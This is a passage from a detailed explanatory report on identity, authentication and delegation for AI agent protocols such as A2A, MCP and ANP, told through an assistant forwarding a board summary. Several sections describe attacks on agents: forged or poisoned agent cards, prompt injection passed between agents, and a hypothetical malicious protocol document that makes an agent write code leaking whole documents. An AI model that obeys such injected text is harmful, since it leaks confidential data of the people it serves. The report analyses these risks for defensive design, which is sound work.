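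The accountant's agent may need permission partway through a task, for example to open last year's accounts in the company's file store. It can then set the task to "authorization required" and explain what it needs. By default, the credential must reach the agent outside the A2A conversation, because any agent that relays a message can read a password or token inside it. The rules were once looser, and Red Hat (2025) described a flow in which the client passed such secondary credentials in the body of the request. Ghumare adds that setting the task to "authorization required" does not itself grant permission, and that an agent must not assume a credential obtained during one interruption covers later messages.

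### What the login protects

A card can declare five types of login:

- an API key
- HTTP authentication, such as a password or a bearer token
- OAuth 2.0
- OpenID Connect, an identity layer on top of OAuth
- mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates

A2A takes this format from the security schemes in OpenAPI 3.2. Like an OpenAPI document, the card describes the login but not how a new caller gets an account, so the company and the accountant's firm have to arrange that themselves. MCP's authorization rules cover more of the process and require PKCE, while an A2A card has only an optional field that shows whether the login requires PKCE.

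The card may also declare no login requirements. An agent must authenticate each request according to the requirements it declares, so an agent that declares none can accept anonymous callers and still follow the specification.

When the assistant sends the board summary, the login mostly protects the accountant's firm, whose agent uses it to decide whose papers to accept. The file store's login, by contrast, protected the company's data from strangers when the assistant fetched the document. The employee now needs to know that the summary is going to the right agent. A2A requires encryption in production and recommends, but does not require, that the client check the server's TLS certificate. Even a valid certificate shows only that the server controls its domain name, which could be a convincing misspelling of the accountant's.

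### How a client checks a signature

Signing a card is optional. A publisher who signs one first has to put it into a standard form, because two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, and a signature covers exact bytes. The publisher leaves out the `signatures` field and most fields that hold default values, then sorts the rest by the rules of the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. The signature covers

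BASE64URL(header) ‖ "." ‖ BASE64URL(canonical card)

where the header names the signing algorithm and the key. To verify it, the client rebuilds the standard form from the card it received, obtains the public key and checks the signature. If somebody has changed the agent's address since the publisher signed the card, the check fails.

The header may include a web address for the public key, and an attacker who replaces the whole card can replace that address too. A client that fetches the key from that address will then accept the attacker's signature as valid. The specification lets clients keep their own store of trusted keys, which prevents this attack if the accountant's key is already in the store.

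An attacker could also delete the signature. Clients "should" verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but a client that accepts unsigned cards will proceed without one. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation for an agent-building framework, describes signing and verification as features that developers must turn on separately. It warns that a substituted card could send calls to another host or drop a login requirement. Cards also have no expiry date, so an attacker might reuse an old signed card that lists an abandoned address, as long as the card's key remains valid.

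Ghumare recommends client-side verification above any other security work on A2A, but treats identity as a separate question. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published the card. The company still has to decide whether that key belongs to its accountant and whether to send the accountant its papers.

### The private extended card

An agent can offer a second, fuller card to callers who have logged in, and this card may differ from caller to caller. The accountant's firm could use it to list a service for board papers that it doesn't want to advertise publicly, or to show each client its own usage limits.

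This hides useful information from strangers looking for targets. The specification still advises against including internal addresses or unmasked credentials, since any authenticated client could leak them. The assistant should use the extended card in place of the public one while logged in, so it would make sense to check the new card's signature as well.

### Decisions left to each organization

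The A2A Protocol specification requires an agent to check authorization on every operation and to show callers only the tasks they are allowed to see. It also recommends that an agent give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to open it, so that outsiders can't discover tasks by guessing IDs. But each organization sets its own rules for who may see what.

That freedom could expose the board summary to the employee's colleagues. The specification allows access rules based on individual users, projects or whole organizations. If the accountant's firm treats the company as a single customer, anyone with the company's login may be able to list the employee's task and read the summary in its history. The agent would be following the rules, because the firm chose a boundary that includes the whole company.

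Developers also have to write these checks. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1 0 0 CR2 is released* (2026) describes tests for a new task-authorization hook in the Java toolkit, added more than a year after A2A's launch. The hook gives the check a standard place in the code, but developers still have to supply the rule.

Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A to connect parts of its internal assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. Eon's engineers would still choose A2A, but their system ran inside one company, where the same people could fix both ends. The employee and her accountant would need two companies to agree on how to identify her, which gets harder when agents delegate to further agents.

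### What changed after the launch

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after launching it. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added the signature field in July 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and specified how to produce and check a signature. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes version 1.0 as the first stable version ready for production.

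Version 1.0 also added OAuth's device code flow, which lets a person approve access on a separate device, and the field for PKCE. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists two older flows as removed: the implicit flow, because it can leak tokens through browser history, and the password flow, because it exposes the user's password. The specification still defines both but marks them as deprecated, so developers may continue to encounter them.

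Older behaviour will also persist because the developer toolkits can support both versions. The Agentic AI Foundation, which the A2A project joined in August 2026, points out that a request without a version header counts as version 0.3, not the latest one.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is no longer a separate competitor to A2A. Blair and Segal (2025), in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, write that IBM Research created ACP for its BeeAI agent platform and gave it to the Linux Foundation the month it launched. A2A appeared a few weeks later with much the same purpose. The two teams announced a merger in August 2025, and ACP's maintainers archived its code repository. Besen and Gutowska, in *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?*, write that the ACP team was winding down development and contributing its technology to A2A, and they direct existing users to a migration guide.

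The merger removed a rival but did not make A2A universal. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* counted more than 150 supporters in April 2026. In November, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. The two figures are compatible because an organization can support the protocol without running it.

### Was A2A secure from the start?

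In June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025) introduced A2A as a protocol for "secure agent-to-agent communication". That description is defensible because A2A reused established web logins at launch, while MCP began with no authorization framework. A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, part of the early documentation, also required encryption and told organizations to grant callers only the permissions they needed.

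A2A had security from the start for a caller logging in to a known agent, but much less for a client deciding which unknown agent to trust. For about three months the agent card had no signature field, and it took eleven months for a stable version to settle the signing method. Early users could restrict access to a private card, as A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* advised, but this did not prove to a client who had written the card.

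Signatures have since narrowed that gap, but they can't establish that a card is true. A dishonest operator can put a valid signature on a card that falsely promises expert accounting. The operator can also put instructions for the client's model in the card's description. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* calls this context poisoning and lists it alongside shadowing, in which an attacker imitates a legitimate agent. Checking the signature against a known key helps with shadowing, but not with poisoning by the card's real publisher.

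Prompt injection can also pass from one agent to another along with the task. If the supplier's hidden sentence ends up in the board summary, the accountant's agent receives it in a message marked `ROLE_USER`. That label means only that the message came from the client, so the accountant's model may mistake the sentence for the employee's own request, as it might with a message from a chat panel. The agent's reply could also carry an injected instruction back to the assistant.

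The protocol also doesn't limit what the accountant's firm does with the summary. The standard card has no field for how long an agent keeps data or whether it shares the data with others. The specification recommends retention policies and a way for users to request deletion, but the assistant can't check either from outside. An accountant can also forward any email, but with A2A, software may pass the summary to other tools or agents before a person at the firm has read it.

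The company can reduce the risk by putting the accountant's address and public key in the assistant's configuration, and by having the employee approve the exact text before the assistant sends it. It can also use a contract to restrict what the firm later does with the text. Enforcing that contract would depend largely on the firm's own records, because the accountant's agent decides which messages to keep in the task history and does not have to reveal which tools it used.

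## Decentralized agent networks

Before the assistant could send the board summary over A2A, the company and the accountant's firm had to arrange a login. Decentralized agent networks aim to remove that step by letting two agents find each other and check each other's identity, even if they have never been in contact and their owners share no identity provider.

The main example is the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project that began in 2024. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare ANP's identity system to email, where each provider runs its own accounts and a common protocol connects the providers. They consider OAuth relatively complex for this purpose because it was not designed to identify callers across unrelated systems. They did not use blockchains because they doubted that blockchains would scale.

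### ANP's three layers

The bottom layer handles identity and encryption. Each agent has a decentralized identifier (DID), which resolves to a DID document listing the agent's public keys and addresses. Two agents can use their keys to encrypt messages end to end, so a company that relays an agent's traffic can't read it.

The middle layer is the meta-protocol layer, where agents negotiate in ordinary language how they will communicate. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), an evaluation of protocol risk in multi-agent systems, describes this layer as optional.

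The top layer covers description and discovery. The accountant's firm would publish a description of its agent, much like an A2A agent card, and list it at `/.well-known/agent-descriptions` on its domain. An assistant can read the list if it knows the domain, or otherwise query a search service that agents register with. Neither route shows that a domain belongs to the accountant.

### One login, step by step

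ANP's own kind of web-hosted identifier is called `did:wba`, short for "web-based agent". Suppose the assistant's identifier is `did:wba:agent.company.example:assistant`. A draft by the W3C Community Group on agent protocols describes a login in which the assistant first builds a short record:

```json
{
  "nonce": "7f3a91",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z",
  "service": "agent.accountant.example",
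  "did": "did:wba:agent.company.example:assistant"
}
```

The nonce is a value that the assistant uses only once. The login then runs as follows:

1. The assistant puts the record into a standard form with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which A2A also uses, and signs its hash: signature = Sign(private key, SHA-256(JCS(record))).
2. It connects to the accountant's agent over HTTPS and checks the web certificate for that domain. Its first request carries the DID, nonce, timestamp, key name and signature in a header.
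3. The accountant's agent turns the DID into a web address, `https://agent.company.example/assistant/did.json`, and downloads the DID document.
4. It finds the named public key in the document, rebuilds the record with its own domain as the service, and verifies the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the agent applies its own access rules. It can then return a token for later requests, or refuse with a 403 reply.

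Including the service name has the same effect as audience binding. If the accountant's agent forwarded the signature to the company's bank, the bank would rebuild the record with its own domain and the check would fail. However, the later token is a bearer token, and the draft's sample lasts a day.

The signed record doesn't cover the message, so a relay that can decrypt the HTTPS traffic could replace an unencrypted board summary without invalidating the signature. ANP's own specification now handles this better. According to its *Appendix B*, the login uses HTTP Message Signatures with a content digest, a hash of the request body.

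Step 3 also requires the accountant's agent to fetch an address chosen by a caller it has not yet authenticated. This creates another risk of server-side request forgery, and one identifier in the draft even specifies a port number.

### The remaining trust in domains and certificates

W3C's *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (2025) explains that the design allows DIDs to work without certificate authorities, but ANP's web-based method depends on them. Anyone who can change `did.json` can add a key and log in as the assistant. This could be the web host, a thief with an administrator's password, or somebody who buys the domain after the company lets it lapse. An attacker who hijacks the domain's DNS records and obtains a certificate could also serve a false copy of the file.

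"Decentralized" here means that no single identity provider serves everyone. Domain registrars, DNS operators and certificate authorities keep their power, which seems acceptable because remote MCP servers and A2A agents depend on them too.

Some identifiers reduce this dependence by including a fingerprint of the agent's public key. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) shows one that begins with `did:wba:awiki.ai:cgw:k1_`, followed by the fingerprint. If someone replaces the key in the document, the fingerprint no longer matches and the login fails. This protects the accountant only if the firm already has the correct identifier. ANP also accepts an older kind of identifier, `did:web`, without the fingerprint check, and *Appendix B* advises developers not to reject agents merely for using it.

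### Agents that negotiate their own protocol

ANP's meta-protocol layer draws on Agora, a design that Marro, La Malfa and colleagues proposed in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024). Their starting point is that agents can discuss anything in natural language, but running a model on every message is expensive and the wording may be ambiguous. A fixed format is cheap and precise, but somebody has to program it.

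Agora uses protocol documents, which describe a message format and its meaning in plain text. A document's hash serves as its name, so no central body has to assign one. When an agent receives a request with a hash it doesn't recognize, its model reads the document and replies. If similar requests keep coming, the model writes a routine that handles later ones without it. Agents can also pass protocol documents to agents that didn't take part in negotiating them. Marro and colleagues designed the system to run without human supervision and demonstrated it with 100 agents.

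ANP adds a testing stage. After the two agents agree on a protocol, each generates code for it, and they test the code on data they have also negotiated.

This gives an attacker a new method of attack, because a stranger's prose now determines what code an agent writes. Suppose a dishonest filing agent proposes a protocol document that requires every summary to include its source document in a field called `evidence`, so that the recipient can check the figures, as an accountant might want to. If the assistant's model agrees, it writes a routine that attaches the full board document, and the routine does the same with every later summary. No model reads those messages, so none can notice the leak. Joint testing wouldn't reveal it either, since the code does what the two agents agreed and the attacker helped choose the test data.

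The document could then spread to agents that have never dealt with its author. The agents can use its hash to check that they all have the same text, but not that the text is safe. This example is hypothetical, but Anbiaee and colleagues point out that Agora's design assumes that agents cooperate and has no explicit threat model.

The hash makes it easy for a team to defend itself by reviewing a protocol document once and configuring its agent to accept only that hash, much as it would pin a skill. The agent could then no longer negotiate freely with strangers, which the design was meant to allow, but that restriction seems worth accepting for confidential papers.

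### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender controlled the private key for a public key listed in the DID document. If the accountant's agent has dealt with that key before, it can reasonably treat the caller as the same party, unless somebody has stolen the key. It can't conclude from the signature that the caller is honest or that its figures are right. If the board summary contains the supplier's hidden sentence, the message carrying it will still be correctly signed.

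The signature also doesn't show that the employee authorized the transfer. ANP has a second key, listed under `humanAuthorization` in the DID document, that is meant to show this. Chang and colleagues require agents to use it for high-risk operations, such as moving money or disclosing private information. The agent must first ask the person to unlock the key, for example with a fingerprint or password. Extensions to OAuth are instead meant to record the person's authority in the token.

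The accountant's agent can check which key signed the request, but not how the company stores that key. If a developer leaves both keys where the assistant can use them, the assistant can produce a "human" signature by itself. Even if the keys are stored properly, the person may approve a misleading description of the task. Chang and colleagues leave it to agent developers to keep the keys separate.

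### Lost keys, revocation and unlimited identities

If the company loses the assistant's private key, it can usually publish a new public key, because it still controls the domain. This is harder if the identifier contains a fingerprint of the old key, because the new key won't match it. ANP also has readable names called handles, which point to DIDs. A handle could stay the same while the DID behind it changes.

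A stolen key is more urgent. The company can delete it from the DID document, but a service that saved an old copy of the document may still accept the key. Tokens that services have already issued are a separate problem. Ehtesham and colleagues call for revoking them when an agent shuts down, and warn that expired identifiers can remain in registries and caches.

*The did:webvh DID Method*, from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, adds a verifiable history to web-hosted identifiers. The owner signs each change and can commit in advance to the next key, so a thief who has only the current key can't replace it with their own. Outside parties can approve changes or watch for an owner who tampers with the history. At the W3C group's meeting on July 29, members discussed an ANP proposal to support this method alongside `did:web` and `did:wba` (Chang, 2026). They were still working out how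 agents should register and manage identities over time.

Revocation can't stop someone from returning under a new identity, because anyone can create a decentralized identifier (DID) without permission, and one domain can hold any number of them. A fraudster blocked by a firm can come back with a new DID or use hundreds of them to pose as many satisfied clients. Security researchers call the second tactic a Sybil attack.

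Good privacy practice also means using more identities. Chang and colleagues recommend separate DIDs for purposes such as shopping and food delivery, and IETF's *AEP did:web* (2026), a draft proposal, recommends a separate identifier and key for each service where an agent's operator needs to avoid tracking. Services then can't easily link the activities of any one user, including one who cheats.

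China's national standards for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, instead rely on registration providers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that these providers verify each agent, allocate its identity code and can later suspend or revoke it. This makes throwaway identities harder to obtain and gives victims somewhere to complain, but a provider's mistake can shut out an honest agent.

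### What InterSAGE and other proposals add

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes trust layers that could work with MCP, A2A or ANP. Each agent would carry an identity card with separately verifiable signatures for its developer, code, operator and deployment, so an attacker who broke into the operator's systems could not pass off different code as the developer's.

Under InterSAGE, the skills and tools that an agent advertises also need credentials. The distributor or provider signs each one and ties it to the agent's DID, so another agent can't copy it. Permissions can only narrow on the way from the developer to the running agent:

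S(running agent) ⊆ … ⊆ S(operator) ⊆ S(developer)

Here S is the set of permitted actions. If the developer never allowed payments, a mistake in the operator's settings can't enable them. Each agent also signs a log of its actions, and hashes link the entries so that later changes are detectable.

This would give the accountant's firm much more information than a bare DID. But Zou and colleagues overstate the protection when they write that an agent could not advertise skills it does not hold. A credential shows only that an issuer vouched for the skill, and the issuer may be careless or dishonest. An operator who controlled the part of the operating system that guards the log's signing key could presumably sign false entries. The paper describes an architecture and leaves detailed proofs, performance tests and deployment experience to later publications.

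ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides a way to track agents' reputations. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes its three registries, which hold agents' identities, signed feedback about them and the findings of independent validators. A new client could consult these records before hiring an agent. But a signature on a review shows only which key signed it, so the system still needs a defense against Sybil attacks, in which one party posts reviews under many keys.

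*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), written by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, proposes a narrower scheme. An automated client signs its web requests and adds a header with the location of the client's public keys. This does much of what ANP's login does without DIDs or protocol negotiation, which may make it easier to adopt, although it leaves discovery between agents to other systems.

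### Deployment and the case for identity first

There is little public evidence that these networks are used. Chang's presentation of AWiki, a messaging product built on ANP, names one real-world case, the investment firm Jinqiu Capital, which uses it for an official account and recruitment page. Users install AWiki through a skill, so they must trust the skill as well as the protocol. The number of agents registered on blockchains is much larger. Nevermined's *Standards & Interoperability*, a vendor's blog post, counts 34,278 ERC-8004 agents on the BNB Smart Chain alone by March 2026. But registrations are a poor measure of working agents when one person can create many.

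Supporters argue that identity is easier to build in at the start than to add later. Chang and colleagues write that ANP has treated authentication, privacy and permission control as core mechanisms "from its initial design". Under ANP, an agent can identify itself in its first request to a party it has not dealt with before. Zou and colleagues complain that the industry has standardized communication first, and doubt that patches to individual protocols can close the resulting gaps. MCP's history lends some support to this argument, because its maintainers have had to revise the authorization rules repeatedly while people were already using it.

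Few attackers have had a reason to test the security of decentralized agent networks. Anbiaee and colleagues found in early 2026 that research on ANP and Agora lacked rigorous security assessments and experiments under attack. The W3C group's draft still has a placeholder for its security analysis. At the July 15 meeting, members discussed the reuse of bearer tokens and how agents find each other (Chang, 2026).

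ANP's designers started with identity, but they have also had to strengthen the identity system by moving to signatures that cover the message body. Starting with identity gave them an obvious place to make that change, and ANP's small user base probably made it easy.

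## Telling the agent apart from the person it acts for

Under ANP an agent signs in as itself. In the running example the assistant uses the employee's token instead, which causes trouble when somebody has to read the file store's audit log:

```text
2026-12-04 09:30  employee@company.example  read_document  board-november
```

The employee was in a meeting at 9:30. The assistant may have opened the document for her, or a colleague may have used her unlocked laptop. The log doesn't show which happened, because the file store copied the name from the token, and the token had her name in both cases.

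A useful log would distinguish three parties. The user is the employee whose authority the request relies on. The client is the assistant software, which may have the same client ID for everyone who uses it. The agent instance is the running copy that made the call, with its own task and conversation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) gives each party its own field in the token: `sub` for the user, `client_id` for the software and `act.sub` for the agent instance.

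Recording the client ID would show that the request came through the assistant, but not which copy of it. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains why companies often can't tell the copies apart. Agent platforms now host many agents for each customer, for example one per chat channel or code repository. The person who creates an agent typically isn't allowed to issue credentials for it, so all the agents in an installation share one credential. If one of them deletes a folder, the server has no record of which agent did it.

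### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth has had a way to record the agent since 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways for one party to use another's rights. With impersonation, the token identifies only the employee, and the file store treats the assistant as though it were her. The login service can still limit what the token permits and how long it lasts. With delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the token names both the employee and the assistant.

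Impersonation is easier to adopt because a file store that supports only user accounts needs no changes. With delegation, the file store must also read the agent's name and have rules for handling it.

### One exchange, then another

To get a delegated token, the assistant trades in credentials it already has:

1. It sends the login service a subject token, which represents the employee, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. It also specifies the server it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
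2. The login service validates both tokens and applies the company's policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the login service issues a new token for that server.

The actor token is optional, but without it the exchange can only produce impersonation. The login service should also authenticate whoever makes the request, since otherwise a thief with one stolen token could exchange it for others. The employee's token can include a `may_act` field naming the party allowed to act for her, and the login service can check this field before approving the exchange.

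Once decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://files.example/mcp",
  "exp": 1796376900,
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "scope": "documents.read documents.write",
  "act": {"sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/7f3d"}
}
```

The employee is the subject and agent `7f3d` is the actor. The assistant has write access because it will save the summary in the file store. Suppose it now hands the job of extracting the text to a sub-agent, `b216`, which only needs to read. A second exchange changes two fields:

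```json
{
  "scope": "documents.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/b216",
    "act": {"sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/7f3d"}
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that passed on the work. The employee is still the subject. The sub-agent has fewer rights than its parent only because the login service issued a narrower scope. Jones and colleagues leave the choice of scope to each deployment, so a carelessly configured login service could give every sub-agent its parent's full access.

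### What the file store can enforce

The file store can enforce the scope, audience and expiry time, and it can refuse either the employee or `b216`. It may log `7f3d`, but Jones and colleagues call the entries for earlier actors "informational only" and forbid the store to use them in access decisions.

This affects where a company can block an agent it distrusts. If an attacker controls `7f3d`, blocking `7f3d` at the file store won't stop the sub-agents it has already started. The company has to either block each sub-agent by name, or stop the login service from accepting new exchanges and wait for the sub-agents' tokens to expire.

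The chain is also only as reliable as the login service that wrote it. The agents don't sign their own entries, so if the login service leaves one out, the file store receives a shorter chain that looks complete.

### A company approves access once

Under the ordinary MCP login flow, each employee has to approve the assistant's access to each server. A company with dozens of servers can't set one policy for all of them, and an employee might connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that constant prompts lead to "consent fatigue", in which users approve requests without reading them.

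Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension, moves the access decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to work applications. It relies on a signed Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), which Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes as a statement that this user may reach this server through this client.

Suppose an outside vendor runs the file store and its login service. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the process runs as follows:

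1. The employee signs in to the assistant through her company's identity provider, and the assistant keeps the resulting identity token.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider to exchange that token for an ID-JAG addressed to the vendor's login service.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as whether her department may use the file store. If so, it signs the ID-JAG.
4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the vendor's login service and receives an access token.

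*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) lets the vendor's login service narrow or refuse the access that an ID-JAG permits. Atlassian, which has added the extension to its MCP server as a private beta, still issues its own access tokens after checking the company's statement.

An ID-JAG solves the approval problem but leaves the audit problem unsolved, because its required fields identify the user and the client but not the agent instance. Parecki and colleagues write that the client's identity is "not a substitute for actor identity". A client may send an actor token with its request, but the draft doesn't define how to process it. They warn that, without such rules, a client could combine a genuine employee's token with an unrelated agent's token and overstate what that agent may do.

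The design also depends on an identity provider that both sides already trust. It works with the vendor, whose login service accepts the employee's company sign-in. The accountant's firm probably doesn't accept that sign-in, and the assistant can't reuse an ID-JAG issued for the vendor because the draft forbids presenting it to a different login service. Delegation between the employee's company and the accountant's firm would still need a separate agreement.

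### Consent that outlasts the request

Token exchange can make permission hard to withdraw. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If the employee cancels the assistant's access at 9:32, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the login service has its own way to pass on the cancellation. Their sample token for a back-end service lasts one minute, which leaves little time for misuse.

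Other tokens may last much longer. The documentation for Enterprise-Managed Authorization promises that revoking an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". That is too strong. The identity provider can stop issuing ID-JAGs at once, but a client may reuse one that hasn't expired, and nothing in the draft cancels access tokens that the vendor has already issued. The longest period of leftover access is therefore

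remaining life of the ID-JAG + life of the access token.

In the draft's sample responses, an ID-JAG lasts five minutes and an access token lasts a day. A vendor could issue shorter-lived tokens, or have the file store check each token with the login service before accepting it.

Consent can also become stale, because an agent may still be relying on it long after the user gave it. An identity provider may let the assistant obtain new ID-JAGs with a refresh token, a credential for getting further tokens without another login. One sample refresh token in the draft lasts 14 days. The company can reapply its policy at each renewal, for example to deny access to an employee who has changed departments, but nobody asks the employee whether she still wants the task done.

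### Agents that run with no user present

Suppose the company also has an agent that indexes new board papers at two in the morning. No one is there to log in, so a developer may paste an API key into the agent's settings. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agents. These keys typically last a long time and are hard to replace, and they don't identify the program that uses them.

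Workload identity federation removes the need for the key. A workload is a running program, and the platform that hosts it can usually identify it. An administrator configures the file store's login service once to trust statements signed by that platform. The platform then issues the agent a short-lived signed statement, which the agent exchanges for an access token.

Carleton, one of MCP's maintainers, proposes a version for platforms that create agents constantly. The main fields of a statement might look like this:

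```json
{
  "iss": "https://company.agents.example",
  "sub": "wimse://company.agents.example/agent/41c8",
  "name": "Board Paper Indexer",
  "groups": ["board-office"]
}
```

The agent is now the subject because it acts for itself. Its identifier never changes and never belongs to another agent, so old log entries stay accurate even if somebody renames the agent. The file store's administrator decides what members of `board-office` may do.

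The login service must accept an agent it has no record of, as long as the right platform signed the statement. This saves an administrator from registering every new agent, but anyone who stole the platform's signing key could invent an agent and put it in any group. Carleton limits the damage by requiring a separate issuer for each customer. He leaves agents that act for a user to other documents, so his design would identify the indexer but not the assistant's role in the employee's request.

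### Tokens that a thief can't use

Naming the agent in a token doesn't stop an attacker from using it, because most access tokens are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If an attacker copies one from a log and uses it to open files, the file store will record the access under the names of the employee and her assistant.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, tie each token to a cryptographic key. The assistant creates a key pair, and the login service binds the token to the public key. The assistant then attaches a fresh signature to every request:

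proof = Sign(private key, method, address, time, unique ID, SHA-256(token))

The file store checks that the signature matches the key bound to the token, and that the address and method match the request. A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof.

DPoP also helps when servers neglect audience checks. A malicious server that receives the assistant's token can't use it elsewhere because it never receives the private key. Fett and colleagues argue that audience restrictions have proved "prohibitively cumbersome" for many deployments and that binding tokens to keys is more robust. WorkOS's report that MCP developers often omit the audience check supports their argument.

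A DPoP proof is less specific in MCP than in many web services. It covers the request's method and address but not its body, and MCP clients send every tool call as a POST to the same address. The same proof would therefore fit a call to `read_document` or `delete_document`, and only the encrypted connection protects the body. A server can stop an attacker from reusing a copied proof by rejecting any proof whose unique ID it has already seen.

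Fett and colleagues do not try to defend against an attacker whose code runs inside the client. Such code can use the key to sign anything, and they see no feasible defence at this layer. Prompt injection has much the same effect without any code, because the assistant itself signs the request that the hidden sentence caused.

### How far the standards have come

MCP's maintainers acknowledge most of these gaps. In their roadmap, updated on November 16 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they write that MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". They add that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, while a growing share of callers are agents that work for an absent user or start sub-agents that should have less authority.

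The maintainers' priorities have changed quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap from March listed proposals for DPoP and workload identity as under review but outside their main work for that cycle. By August, agent identity was part of one of five priority areas. By November, the working group responsible for it was still forming, and the maintainers had moved the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027. The roadmap describes intentions, so some of this work may arrive later or in another form.

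| Mechanism | Underlying standard | Place in MCP, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange | Published in 2020 | Planned for agent identity and delegation |
| ID-JAG | Draft | In use through a stable extension |
| Workload identity federation | Several drafts | Proposed extension |
| DPoP | Published in 2023 | Specification not yet final |

Enterprise-Managed Authorization is the furthest along. Its stable release came in June, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and the Model Context Protocol launch announcement also lists support from Anthropic's Claude products, Visual Studio Code and seven server providers, including Figma and Linear. A community group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, proposed testing whether different companies' clients and servers work together under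 the extension (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

Most of the remaining work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is in drafts. McGuinness argues that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated agent across different kinds of token, so companies use their own conventions. His draft would standardize the `act` field and add a label for the kind of entity acting. In September 2026, the IETF's group on workload identity replaced the draft by Kasselman and colleagues with its own version, which has more standing than an individual proposal.

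The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre released a concept paper on software and agent identity for comment in February, according to SecureW2's *What Is IETF AIMS?*. SecureW2, which sells authentication software, also cites a 2025 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 40% of organizations had agents in production. Only 18% were highly confident that their systems could manage those agents' identities and permissions.

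### Whether the employee wanted this action

Even with all these mechanisms, the supplier's hidden sentence could make the assistant email the full board document to a second address. The mail service would now record both the employee and `7f3d` in its log, which would help an investigator but would not stop the email.

In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the problem arises after an agent receives a "mission", usually in ordinary language. Something has to translate the mission into specific permissions before the agent requests access, and the draft leaves that translation out of scope.

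One proposed remedy is step-up consent, which Auth0 describes as an MCP server asking for a further permission only when the task needs it. The employee might then see a request for permission to send mail just as the assistant tries to send some. That could make her suspicious if she had asked only for a summary, but here she asked for an email. If the prompt shows only the permission, her approval allows the assistant to send mail to the attacker's address as well as the accountant's.

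The ID-JAG draft also allows step-up authentication, in which the identity provider requires a fresh login before it issues a grant. The login shows that the employee was recently at her computer, but she may not know what the assistant is about to do.

A signed mandate, much like the record that Kale proposed in SC Media, would be more specific because it would describe the action the user approved. The ID-JAG draft already has a field that could carry the details, called `authorization_details`. A mail service could define an entry such as this:

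```json
{
  "type": "send_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "papers@accountant.example"
}
```

The mail service could then reject the attacker's address if it understands and enforces the entry. But if the model fills in the recipient after reading the supplier's page, the mandate may contain the attacker's address and still have a valid signature. The employee should therefore choose the accountant from her address book before the assistant opens the document, or check the address on a screen that the model can't alter.

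Policy checks don't require anyone to record the employee's wishes. Bu (2026), in a message to an IETF mailing list, recommends separating the part of the agent that plans from the part that uses credentials. If an injected instruction confuses the planner, the credential-using part can still apply a narrower policy. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to credentials. For the board document, the company could allow the credential-using part to send confidential papers only to approved outside addresses.

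Such a rule would block an unknown address, but it would let an injected instruction send the full document to the company's law firm if that firm were on the approved list. A mandate naming the accountant would block both. Mandates are harder to write when the employee asks the assistant to "deal with the year-end papers", because she may not know in advance who needs them. The company would then have to rely on the broader policy or ask her to approve each recipient as the work proceeds.

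## Trust labels on messages and tool results

When the employee can't name a recipient in advance, the company needs another way to tell a proper transfer from a leak. Login controls won't distinguish the two, because the assistant has permission both to read the board document and to send mail.

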